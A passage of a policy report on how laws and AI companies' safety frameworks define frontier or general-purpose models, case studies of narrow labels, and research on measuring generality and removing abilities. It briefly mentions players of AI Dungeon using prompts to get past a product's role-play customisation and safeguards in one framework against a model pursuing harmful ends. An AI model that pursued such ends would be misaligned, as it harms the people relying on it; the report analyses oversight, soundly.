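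| New York, original RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | No | None |
| New York, amended RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Yes | Same as California |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | Compute threshold, official designation or context of use | No | Context of use |
| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Results on classified cyber tests | No | None |
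| Superintelligence bill: permanent ban | Outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Only under the first definition | None in the reported definitions |
| Superintelligence bill: precursor traits | Any one of six traits, such as automating AI research | Not for automating AI research | None in the first trait, as reported |
| Superintelligence bill: pause | 10^25 or more operations | No | None in the reported definition |

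## How do companies label their own models, and what do their safety commitments cover?

AI companies have also made voluntary commitments to test certain models for dangerous abilities and report the results. The company usually defines which models are covered, applies that definition and settles doubtful cases, so a label could matter even more here than it does in law. Some of these commitments apply only to general-purpose or "frontier" models, while others cover nearly everything a company releases.

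### The 2024 commitments

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, and to each publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this.

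The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do many different tasks and are at least as capable as the most advanced models. A model that writes excellent software but can do nothing else falls outside this definition because it isn't general-purpose. So does a versatile model that is slightly less capable than the most advanced ones.

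Under the second condition, a model that counts as frontier AI when it is released may no longer count a year later if competitors have overtaken it, even though it is no less capable. The definition also doesn't specify whether a model has to match the leaders in every ability or only in some, so a general model that equals the best at programming but trails in everything else could be classified either way.

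METR (2025) counted twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by March 2025. One was Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming, so a company that focuses on one field doesn't necessarily consider itself exempt.

### How the definition passed into company frameworks

Meta adopted much of the 2024 definition. Version 1.1 of its framework refers to the commitments and covers upcoming Meta models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still uses the term "Frontier AI" for the models whose risks it manages. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* also addresses severe risks from "highly-capable frontier AI models".

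Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a frontier model in more detail. The model must be trained on a large data set, "display significant generality", be able to perform a wide range of distinctive tasks and have high-impact capabilities. The phrase about generality also appears in the EU AI Act, and the one about distinctive tasks resembles California's wording. Google compares the model's general capabilities only with those of other Google models, and the model only has to come near them. Google's best model would therefore still be covered if a competitor had a better one.

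A specialised Google model, such as one that only predicts protein shapes, would not meet this definition. But Google says it may also check models "not on the frontier" for large increases in capability, to see whether they need the full assessment. It treats versions of a model as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, much as the European Commission does. A fine-tuned version therefore stays within the framework even if it is renamed, though Google repeats the full assessment only if the version's new capabilities could undermine the earlier safety conclusions.

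OpenAI has two frameworks with different scopes. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that the company's existing safeguards don't address. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Because the test is based on capability, a coding model could meet it through its hacking ability alone. The framework gives "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release as an example of what it covers, but it doesn't define "frontier model". An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

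That framework is more lenient towards specialised versions. If OpenAI has found that a model doesn't reach the "High" danger threshold, a version it fine-tunes or distils from that model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe the version is significantly more capable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers frontier models as California law defines them and models that the EU classifies as having systemic risk. If OpenAI successfully argued that a model was outside both legal categories, for example because it was not designed for "generality of output", this framework would not cover the model either. The Preparedness Framework could still apply.

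Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also relies on legal definitions. Microsoft runs a first round of tests on any model covered by frontier rules in the EU, California or New York. It does the same when it fine-tunes its own or another company's model with more than a third of the original compute. If it doesn't know how much compute another company's model took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The medical fine-tune on 100 billion tokens described earlier took 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so Microsoft could do about 80 times as much training before reaching that threshold.

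Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the simplest rule. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models, whether or not they are general-purpose. A model sold only for biology would be included. The company can still decide how closely to look at each model, because it may analyse similar models together. When it releases a new model, it has to publish a separate analysis only if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

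The table shows how these rules would apply to a hypothetical coding model that is among the world's best at programming but not competent at anything else.

| Framework | Models covered | The coding model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 commitments | General-purpose models that match the most advanced | Not covered |
| Google | General models near or above the level of Google's others | Not covered, but Google may screen it |
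| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold | Covered if it might be dangerous at hacking |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Models in California's frontier or the EU's systemic-risk category | Depends on those laws |
| Microsoft | Models covered by EU, California or New York frontier rules; very large fine-tunes | Depends on those laws, unless it is a very large fine-tune |
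| Anthropic | All publicly deployed models | Covered |

Some companies' safety frameworks would not cover a model that really is narrow, while under others its narrowness would make no difference. Falsely labeling a general-purpose model as narrow shouldn't change whether it is covered, since none of the frameworks defines covered models by how the company markets them. But each company decides whether its own model is general or potentially dangerous, and outsiders usually see only the decision.

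### NAVER's sorting by purpose

The South Korean internet company NAVER, which also signed the 2024 commitments, sorts AI partly by what it is for. In its first framework, NAVER (2024) divided systems by whether their use was general or special and by how much they needed safeguards:

| | Little need for safeguards | Great need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release and monitor | Withhold until NAVER adds safety measures |
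| Special purpose | Release to authorised users only | Do not release |

Under its scheme, NAVER treated specialised systems more strictly. For example, it would offer AI for developing biochemical materials only to users with specific qualifications. A NAVER team that wanted an easy release would therefore have had a reason to call its product general. NAVER saw specialised systems as having unusual and possibly dangerous abilities, whereas a law that exempts narrow models is based on the assumption that they are less dangerous.

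NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) changed this. NAVER now first asks whether a service belongs to a "special domain", meaning a field that Korea's AI Basic Act treats as high-impact, and still treats those services more strictly. All other services are in the "general domain", where NAVER considers how broadly people can use the service and how much harm it could do. Services that are both narrow in scope and low in impact get the lightest treatment, in which NAVER sets up basic safety measures and then deals mainly with problems that appear after launch.

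A narrow description therefore helps a NAVER shopping assistant, but not a service in a high-impact field such as medicine. A service must also have a low expected impact to get the lightest treatment, so a narrow service that could cause serious financial loss would not qualify.

According to the Korean business newspaper Edaily, NAVER's 2026 framework shifted the focus from individual models and their performance to services and the context in which people use them. NAVER correctly argues that the same model can create different risks in different services, but with a framework organised around services, it may pay less attention to what the model itself can do. In 2024 NAVER planned to assess its most capable systems for loss of human control every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold, but the 2026 framework contains no such schedule.

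### GPT-4.1, "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the safety report that normally accompanies its models. The next day a spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

OpenAI's label for GPT-4.1 described the model's level of ability and did not restrict it to one field. In the terms of the 2024 commitments, OpenAI was saying that the model didn't match the most advanced ones. GPT-4.1 was still a general language model, although OpenAI aimed it at programmers. "We built it for developers," the company's chief product officer wrote, as quoted by VentureBeat.

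This had some support. The AI newsletter Interconnects judged that none of OpenAI's recent releases was "particularly frontier-shifting", because models with comparable performance for the price already existed. The new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April, also reported that even the company's most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, a less capable model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold.

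However, GPT-4.1 scored higher on coding benchmarks than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, two of OpenAI's best-known models, according to the programmer Willison (*GPT-4.1*, 2025). Coding is the skill most relevant to cyberattacks. The framework named o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but gave no test that an outsider could apply to GPT-4.1, so only OpenAI could decide whether better coding was enough to make it a frontier model.

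The model's audience also changed. OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-4.1 only through its API, which mainly software developers use, but added it to ChatGPT because users asked for it. They could choose it there until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. If OpenAI had published less about the model because it was a tool for developers, it would have needed to reconsider that decision when it added the model to ChatGPT. The change didn't affect OpenAI's stated reason, because a model's level of ability doesn't depend on who uses it.

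OpenAI may have run the safety tests without publishing the results, so the missing card doesn't show that it skipped them. OpenAI's framework commits it to releasing results only for "major deployments", another term it leaves undefined. But customers deciding whether to build a product on GPT-4.1 had no system card to consult.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the dispute in California

OpenAI's next disputed label was for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and named after Codex, the company's programming agent. This model did receive a system card, which describes its safety training and the limits on what the agent can do. For example, users can choose which websites the agent may visit for each project, because internet access could lead it to leak passwords or copy code whose licence restricts its use.

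The intended use therefore influenced which risks the card discussed, but OpenAI still treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached the High threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that threshold if it can, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and by this measure the model's programming skill made it more dangerous.

Within days of the release, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments and so might have violated SB 53, a California law that requires large developers of frontier models to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars and that the case could become the law's first test. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

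The Preparedness Framework requires several measures for a model that reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity. If OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally, these include safeguards against misalignment (the model itself pursuing harmful ends). The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers this requirement.

The framework is ambiguous about which models need these safeguards. Its list of required measures includes them unconditionally, but the risk description beside it mentions models that combine hacking skill with "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI could argue that only models with both abilities need the safeguards. The unconditional reading is closer to the text, because the requirement doesn't mention autonomy, but the narrower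 reading better explains why a hacking threshold would call for protection against misalignment.

Neither reading depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex is a narrow model. In its reply to Fortune, OpenAI said it had complied with SB 53, rather than arguing that the law doesn't cover a model designed for coding. OpenAI accepts that its own promises apply to the model, and the dispute is about how it interprets them.

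Three months later OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the framework that California's SB 53 requires. In the section on safety measures, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations without repeating the specific requirement for safeguards against misalignment. The company says the older Preparedness Framework still describes its practices, including some that go beyond the law. Breaking those stricter promises may therefore no longer violate SB 53. OpenAI had an obvious reason to combine its legal commitments for several jurisdictions in one document, so the change doesn't show that it was trying to avoid another complaint.

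### Labels that didn't reduce testing

Other companies have given a model a modest or specialised label and still tested it as a frontier model. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who work at Amazon, describe the company's Nova 2.0 Lite as one of the most capable reasoning models in its series, although the name suggests a small, limited product. It can process text, images and video, and take in a large codebase in a single prompt.

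The researchers evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite in all three high-risk areas in Amazon's framework: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research. They had earlier published a similar report on Amazon's Premier model. Amazon did not use the word "Lite" as a reason to test less, whereas OpenAI used "not a frontier model" as a reason to publish less.

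Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as "purpose-built for Meta's products". Those products include Instagram, WhatsApp and a general AI assistant, so the label identifies where people will use the model but hardly restricts what they can use it for. In the same announcement, Meta called Muse Spark its most powerful model yet and offered some partners access through an API.

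Meta also published a Safety & Preparedness Report on Muse Spark, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The company would have had trouble explaining why its most powerful model didn't need one. A label that refers to a product line would also matter little under the EU's definition of a general-purpose model.

These examples come from large companies. Journalists and researchers watch their releases closely, so these companies risk embarrassment if they call their best models narrow. Smaller developers with specialised models get less attention and often have no published safety framework to break.

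### Microsoft's domain-specific superintelligence

Microsoft has described in narrow terms systems that would be far more capable than any of these. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He described systems that would surpass people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and contrasted them with a single system that could do anything.

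Suleyman presented this as a safer way to develop AI, because a system with a limited task would be easier to control. He was not claiming an exemption from any rule. Bengio made a similar case for specialised models, but he meant models that know less about the world, while Suleyman wants superhuman ability within each field. A field may also be broad. A system that outperforms every doctor would need to know a lot of biology and chemistry, reason about unfamiliar cases and understand what patients tell it.

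A model used for medicine also isn't necessarily narrow. Microsoft's experimental diagnostic system from 2025, MAI-DxO, coordinates general-purpose language models that play different doctors. These models keep all their other abilities, as do those in the legal assistant from the first section.

If Microsoft built a superhuman medical model that was narrow in ability, its safety framework might not detect the danger. The first round of tests would be mandatory only if the model was a very large fine-tune or fell under one of the frontier laws, which cover general models. The tests also look for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. Microsoft deliberately leaves out benchmarks for "application-oriented" abilities, and gives predicting financial markets as an example.

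Microsoft has a good reason to screen its models with general benchmarks. Today's dangerous abilities mostly appear in models that are strong in general, so the benchmarks give a useful early warning and save the company from spending effort on hundreds of minor models. Microsoft plans to replace them with direct tests for abilities such as weapons development as those tests improve. In the meantime, a separate governance programme covers all its models. But the screening relies on a link between dangerous abilities and general ability, and the domain-specific systems that Suleyman describes would make that link less reliable.

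### Companies that really may be narrow

Developers have the best claim to a narrow label when they make models for tasks such as transcribing speech, composing music or forecasting sales from past figures. The European Commission's examples of excluded models, described earlier, support this claim.

A provider of narrow models has little reason to announce that they aren't general-purpose. The AI Act doesn't require it to, few customers will ask, and a public statement would give the AI Office a claim to check. The statement could also embarrass the company if it later added a chat function. A provider's silence is therefore not a sign that it has something to hide.

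### What would show that a label was strategic?

Showing that a company relabelled a model to avoid a rule would require evidence that the description changed while the model's abilities did not, and that the rule was the reason. The best evidence would be internal messages in which employees discuss the wording and the rule together. Without them, an investigator could check whether the company describes the model differently to different audiences, for instance by promising investors an all-purpose model and telling regulators that it only writes code. The timing would also matter, especially if the new description appeared just after a rule took effect and had no commercial explanation.

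None of the cases above meets this standard. GPT-4.1 comes closest, because OpenAI gave the label as its reason for not publishing a system card. But there is no sign that OpenAI had earlier called the model a frontier model, and at least one independent observer agreed that it wasn't a major advance. The revised framework that OpenAI published the day after the release extends to any deployment that might plausibly reach a danger threshold, so it would be a poor way to create a loophole for a particular model, even if the timing might look suspicious.

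In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company that mainly wanted to keep its models outside the law would be unlikely to ask for a stricter one. But it might still benefit if the new rules were harder for smaller competitors to meet, so the request is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives.

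The lack of a proven case is weak evidence of how often strategic labelling happens. The best evidence would be in internal documents, which outsiders rarely see, and a company that privately decides its model is narrow may never publish a label. A regulator or court could demand those documents. Researchers can't, but those with access to the model can test whether it is as narrow as its developer says.

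## Are models sold as narrow really narrow, and can this be measured?

To test whether a model is as narrow as its label, researchers need a way to measure generality, and the AI Act doesn't provide one. When a 2022 survey asked EU start-ups about an earlier draft of the Act's definition of general-purpose AI, 45% thought their systems met it and 13% weren't sure.

### Four approaches to generality

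*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) cites that survey and compares four ways to separate general systems from those with a fixed purpose. The paper was written while legislators were still negotiating the Act.

The simplest approach is to count the distinct tasks a system can do. A regulator would publish a list of tasks and classify a system as general if it can do more than a set number of them, such as ten. Anyone could apply this rule, but the result would depend heavily on the list. O*NET, a US database of occupations, divides work into about 19,500 tasks or into 300 broader activities. On the longer list, recommending economic policies and advising on them are separate tasks. Someone would also have to update the list as new products create new kinds of work.

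The second approach is to measure how well a system performs. A basic autocomplete program could in theory write a complex report, one word at a time, but the report would be useless. Developers already publish results on many benchmarks, which regulators could use. However, some benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended, and a regulator would still have to decide what score is good enough for each task.

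A third approach is to test how easily a system adapts to new tasks. A face-recognition system can't do much without a picture of a face, whereas a language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. This test can reveal a general model inside a narrow product. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, had customised OpenAI's GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found prompts that let them use its other abilities. The test can miss some general systems, because not all of them learn from examples in a prompt. The result also depends on how much retraining the tester allows, since almost any neural network can learn something new with enough retraining.

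The last approach looks for emergent abilities, which appear as developers make a model larger or train it for longer. A model with 100 billion parameters may do things that the same design can't do with one billion. Such unexpected abilities are good evidence of generality, because even the developer doesn't know the full range of what the model can do. But researchers can't reliably predict these abilities, and a model that hasn't shown any may still be general.

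Uuk and colleagues proposed that a system count as general if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches, although they thought the approaches worked best together. The final Act mainly combines the first two by requiring competence at a wide range of tasks. It leaves open whether a task counts if the model can do it only after a little fine-tuning.

### Measuring abilities instead of counting tasks

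Instead of listing tasks, a regulator can measure the abilities that many tasks have in common. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called ADeLe, which uses 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover things that make a question harder for reasons unrelated to ability or knowledge, such as how much work it involves.

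A language model follows written instructions to rate how much of each ability a test question requires, from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. The model being tested then answers 16,108 rated questions. Its score for each ability is the level at which it gets half the questions right.

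The resulting profile is more informative than an average benchmark score. If a question requires level 4 in logical reasoning and a model scores 2, the model will probably fail, however good its other abilities are. Among the 15 language models in the study, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, mathematics and understanding people. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

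Four of the same researchers adapted the method to the AI Act for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025). It published their work in October 2025 in a collection of outside studies. The studies don't represent the Commission's position, but they show in detail how the Commission could use benchmarks to identify general-purpose models.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, begin with 14 mental abilities and keep the four they consider most relevant:

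- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The evaluator first excludes models that can't take instructions for varied tasks, which would remove a typical weather model. The evaluator then measures the four abilities and either averages the scores or counts how many reach a minimum level. Ideally, the levels would correspond to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. Checking level 5 directly would take about 100,000 volunteers, so the researchers suggest estimating the upper levels from easier questions.

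They show how much the classification depends on the cut-off, though they don't set an official one. Of the 15 models they compared, eight average at least 3.5, four reach 4.0 and only one, OpenAI's o1, reaches 4.5. They suggest that 4.0 matches what people intuitively regard as general-purpose and give GPT-4o as an example, but GPT-4o averages only 3.90 in their table.

LLaMA 3.1 405B, a large general model from Meta, also falls short with a score of 3.73, while a DeepSeek model with only 14 billion parameters passes with 4.13. The smaller model probably benefits from having learned to reason from a larger one, and the four chosen abilities don't include the knowledge scales, where size helps most. Even a cut-off of 3.0 would exclude GPT-3.5-Turbo, which powered ChatGPT in early 2023. These cut-offs seem too high for a law that legislators extended because of models like GPT-3.5-Turbo.

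Leaving out knowledge also means that the framework could classify a model trained only on legal documents as general. Such a model might know no chemistry but still become good at comprehension and logic, and the four abilities are useful in every field. Whether that classification is right depends on whether "distinct tasks" means different mental operations or different fields of work. The five knowledge scales would help to identify such a model, so a regulator interested in domain labels should probably keep them.

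The same team's second study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), proposes measuring the four abilities before and after a modification and adding up the differences. If a medical fine-tune lowers one ability from 3.9 to 3.7 and another from 4.1 to 4.0, the total change is 0.3. If all four scores fell by 1.5, the total would be 6.0. The study leaves policymakers to set the threshold for a "new" model.

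They also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question, which would detect changes limited to one field. They prefer comparing ability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their range, but a fine-tune that made a model far better at cardiology might hardly change its profile.

### Two legal models scored on ten task families

Suppose a tester compares the two legal models from the first section. Model A is a general model with extra legal training, and Model B was trained only on legal documents. The scores below are invented and show the percentage of answers that an expert would accept.

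| Task family | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting contracts | 92 | 90 |
| Summarising judgments | 90 | 91 |
| Explaining statutes | 88 | 87 |
| Writing business letters | 78 | 74 |
| Translating | 72 | 36 |
| Solving maths problems | 66 | 22 |
| Programming | 64 | 10 |
| Answering medical questions | 63 | 41 |
| Planning projects | 61 | 38 |
| Answering chemistry questions | 58 | 30 |

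Most people would call Model A general and Model B narrow. Suppose the rule is that a model is general if it is competent in more than half of the families. The verdict then depends on the score that counts as competent:

| Cut-off | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 families: general | 7 families: general |
| 50 | 10 families: general | 4 families: narrow |
| 70 | 5 families: narrow | 4 families: narrow |
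| 80 | 3 families: narrow | 3 families: narrow |

Only the cut-off of 50 gives the obvious answer. At 35, Model B gets credit for medical answers that are wrong more often than right. At 80, the two models look identical because the test doesn't count anything Model A can do outside law.

How the tester divides tasks into families matters just as much. With the cut-off still at 50, the tester could split each of the three legal families into five, so that drafting leases, employment contracts and loan agreements count separately. If every part gets the same score as its original family, Model B is competent in 16 of 22 families and counts as general. If the tester instead merges all legal work into one family, Model B is competent in only two of eight, even though its answers are the same.

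Averages have a similar problem. The ordinary average is 73 for Model A and 52 for Model B, so both pass a cut-off of 50. The harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, gives more weight to low scores. Model A's harmonic mean is 71 and Model B's is 33.

Burden and colleagues found that the type of average made little difference, usually less than a tenth of a level. But they tested only general language models, whose abilities are fairly balanced. The choice matters most for models with very uneven scores, as narrow models should have. A regulator that wanted to identify narrow models would do better to use the harmonic mean.

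Testers can avoid many of these choices when a model is a specialised version of an existing one, by comparing it with the original. If the original is general and the specialised version does almost as well outside its field, the specialised version is general too under nearly any cut-off. Most of the experiments on domain training make this comparison.

### Does training on code make a model narrow?

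Alibaba's Qwen team makes both general models and models for programmers. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) compares one of its coding models with the general model Qwen3-Next:

| Test | General model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of many subjects (MMLU) | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Harder questions on many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 73.5 | 74.5 |
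| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 69.6 | 83.1 |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider-Polyglot) | 52.9 | 66.2 |
| Writing database queries (BIRD-SQL) | 66.6 | 63.6 |

A customer who saw only the first three rows couldn't tell which model was the specialist. The coding model is much better at mathematics, which isn't in its label, and slightly worse at database queries, which are part of programming. On these results, a buyer can learn from the label what the developer was trying to improve, but not what the model can't do.

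Other researchers have found that training on code can improve more than coding ability. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for teaching models to work out what a program will do. The method also raised the models' average mathematics scores by up to 5.33 percentage points.

*CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model, which scores other models' answers during training. Though trained only on code, it beat a comparable general reward model at judging mathematics (79.9 to 75.0) and ordinary chat (83.0 to 80.6). Its lead was larger in mathematics than in code. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) reports an experiment in which fine-tuning on code left scores for common sense and general knowledge essentially unchanged.

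Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to find out why training on code helps models reason. They fine-tuned models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on code, ordinary language or a mixture, with 120,000 examples in each set. Models trained on code or the mixture generally did as well as those trained only on ordinary language, or better, including on tasks unrelated to programming.

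The researchers then damaged the code in various ways and repeated the training, running 3,331 experiments in total. Disrupting the code's structure did more harm than disrupting its meaning, and pseudocode or flowcharts could work as well as real code. The models may therefore be learning to work through problems in an orderly way, which would help in many fields.

The fine-tuned models in these experiments had already learned from broad data before the researchers gave them more code. The results therefore show that training on code needn't remove general abilities, but not that a model trained from scratch on code alone would acquire them. The example that the Commission dropped from its draft guidelines was a model trained only on code. Such a model would learn some ordinary language from comments and documentation, but probably much less about medicine or history than Qwen's coding model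 did.

### Do medical and legal models keep their other abilities?

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares a medical model with the general model Gemma-4-31B-IT. The medical model is much better at difficult health questions. Its accuracy score on them rises from 34.9 to 44.0, and its score for asking about missing information rises from 22.9 to 47.3. Outside medicine, the two models are close:

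| Test | Change from the general model, in points |
|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | +3.20 |
| Questions on many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | +0.82 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | +0.60 |
| Using tools in simulated customer service (τ-bench) | −1.00 |
| Calling software functions (BFCL-v3) | −2.63 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | −2.71 |

Scores fall by 0.3 points on average. A cut-off could separate these models only if it happened to fall within the few points between them, so if Gemma is general-purpose, the medical model is too.

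One successful model could be an exception, because a developer has good reason to publicise a version that kept its abilities. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) specialised seven models with up to 80 billion parameters for law and medicine, then compared each with its original on 28 benchmarks. Some of them work for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research services.

The losses depended on the training method. In instruction fine-tuning, a model learns from sample questions and answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Under matched training conditions, scores fell by an average of 12.7% after instruction fine-tuning but only 2.7% after preference optimisation. These are relative changes, so a drop of 12.7% from a score of 80 would leave about 70.

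The average also includes changes in style and default behaviour. The researchers distinguish what a model can do, what it tends to do and how reliably it follows instructions. Some of the largest changes were in what the models tended to do. For instance, after legal instruction fine-tuning, Gemma models' willingness to attempt requests with missing details fell by 55%, and their answers became much shorter.

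These changes could make a model look narrower than it is. A lawyer who asks an incomplete question about a spreadsheet and gets a refusal may conclude that the model can't handle spreadsheets, even though a more detailed question would have got an answer. Because the AI Act refers to what a model is "capable of", a tester should phrase a request in several ways before concluding that the model lacks an ability.

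After legal instruction fine-tuning, general knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in the Llama models and 11.3% in the Gemma models, but stayed stable in the Qwen models. Performance in other languages fell more, by 29.4% for Llama. Common benchmarks can miss these losses. One legal version of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro and on following instructions, but 16.4% lower on the multilingual tests.

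Thede and colleagues also tested whether the legal content caused the losses. When they trained some of the models on the same amount of general data instead, the losses were similar overall but affected different abilities. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from further training of any kind, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that legal training gradually turns a general model into a legal one.

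Only half of the instruction data was legal or medical, and the rest was general, so a company that used only legal data might see larger losses. However, removing the general data from the legal mixture weakened some abilities and improved others. A bigger dataset or much longer training could still cause larger losses. The models in this study became less reliable in some areas, but a model that keeps about 90% of its general knowledge and skills is still general-purpose.

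### Can a developer remove the other abilities?

A developer that wants a narrow model could train one only on narrow data, or take a general model and remove what the narrow task doesn't need. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) found difficulties with both.

The researchers first studied narrow training with a puzzle. A small neural network received a string of ones and zeros and had to decide whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Four easy versions used four positions each, and a hard version combined all 16. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the hard version alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When they included the easy versions in the training, 27 of the 40 networks learned the hard one, most of them with a tenth as many examples.

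The networks apparently had to learn the easy skills before they could learn the harder ones. If the same is true of law, a model trained only on judgments might struggle with arguments that depend on arithmetic or everyday knowledge, and its developer would have a technical reason to use broad data. But the researchers call their puzzle contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a large collection of text.

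The main difficulty with filtering training data, where the developer removes unwanted subjects before training starts, is again that it may remove material the desired skill depends on. The advantage is that the model never learns most of the unwanted subject, so later training has less to restore. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. If so, a customer would find it harder to teach chemistry to a filtered model than to restore chemistry that a developer had only suppressed. But a filter can miss passages on the unwanted subject, so the developer would still have to test the model.

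In the next experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two groups of puzzles, then pruned them, deleting neurons to keep one skill and remove the other. The two skills often shared neurons. Even after the researchers had pruned as much as they could without destroying the wanted skill, a little more training could often bring back part of the unwanted one. How much returned varied between networks, and in some the unwanted skill was permanently lost.

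Pruning worked better when the researchers first trained the network to rely on fewer connections. After that training, they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. A skill can therefore be selectively removed from a small network, but ordinary pruning doesn't guarantee it.

The researchers also pruned a language model with about a billion parameters and retrained it on Python code. For a given amount of data, this produced a better small Python model than distilling a larger model or training from scratch. But after retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons that a developer could keep while discarding the rest. The researchers tested the pruned and distilled models only on Python, so their results show that the models were smaller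 and good at Python, but not that they were narrow.

Another method, unlearning, tries to remove a chosen skill from a model. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) reports experiments with mathematics, programming and particular languages. Performance on the target skill fell by more than 80%, while general knowledge and other skills fell by less than 10%. At that rate, a model that had solved 60% of maths problems would solve fewer than 12%.

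That is a large effect, but it removes one skill and keeps the rest. To make a narrow model, a developer would have to repeat the process for medicine, chemistry, translation and every other skill outside the advertised field. If each round also reduced the wanted skill by 5%, ten rounds would leave about 60% of it (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). A low score also doesn't prove that an ability is gone, since further training might restore it. The puzzle networks show that this can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens in models with billions of parameters.

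Removing nearly all of a model's abilities while keeping one valuable skill is much harder than just damaging the model. A tester can check for hidden abilities by briefly fine-tuning the narrowed model on a subject the developer tried to remove. If it improves much faster than a similar model that never learned the subject, the developer probably suppressed the ability without removing it.

### Which domain labels match the model?

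The way a developer built a model is a better guide to its abilities than the name of the field in the label:

| Label and how the developer made the model | Does the label match? |
|---|---|
| Forecasting, transcription or another fixed operation; the model can't follow instructions for other tasks | Usually |
| Law or medicine; a general language model with extra training | Rarely |
| Coding; a model that also learned from broad text | Rarely |
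| Law or coding; a language model trained from scratch on that field alone | Uncertain; depends on the data and on how one counts tasks |
| Any field; a general model after pruning, distillation or unlearning | Uncertain until someone tests it outside the field and after further training |

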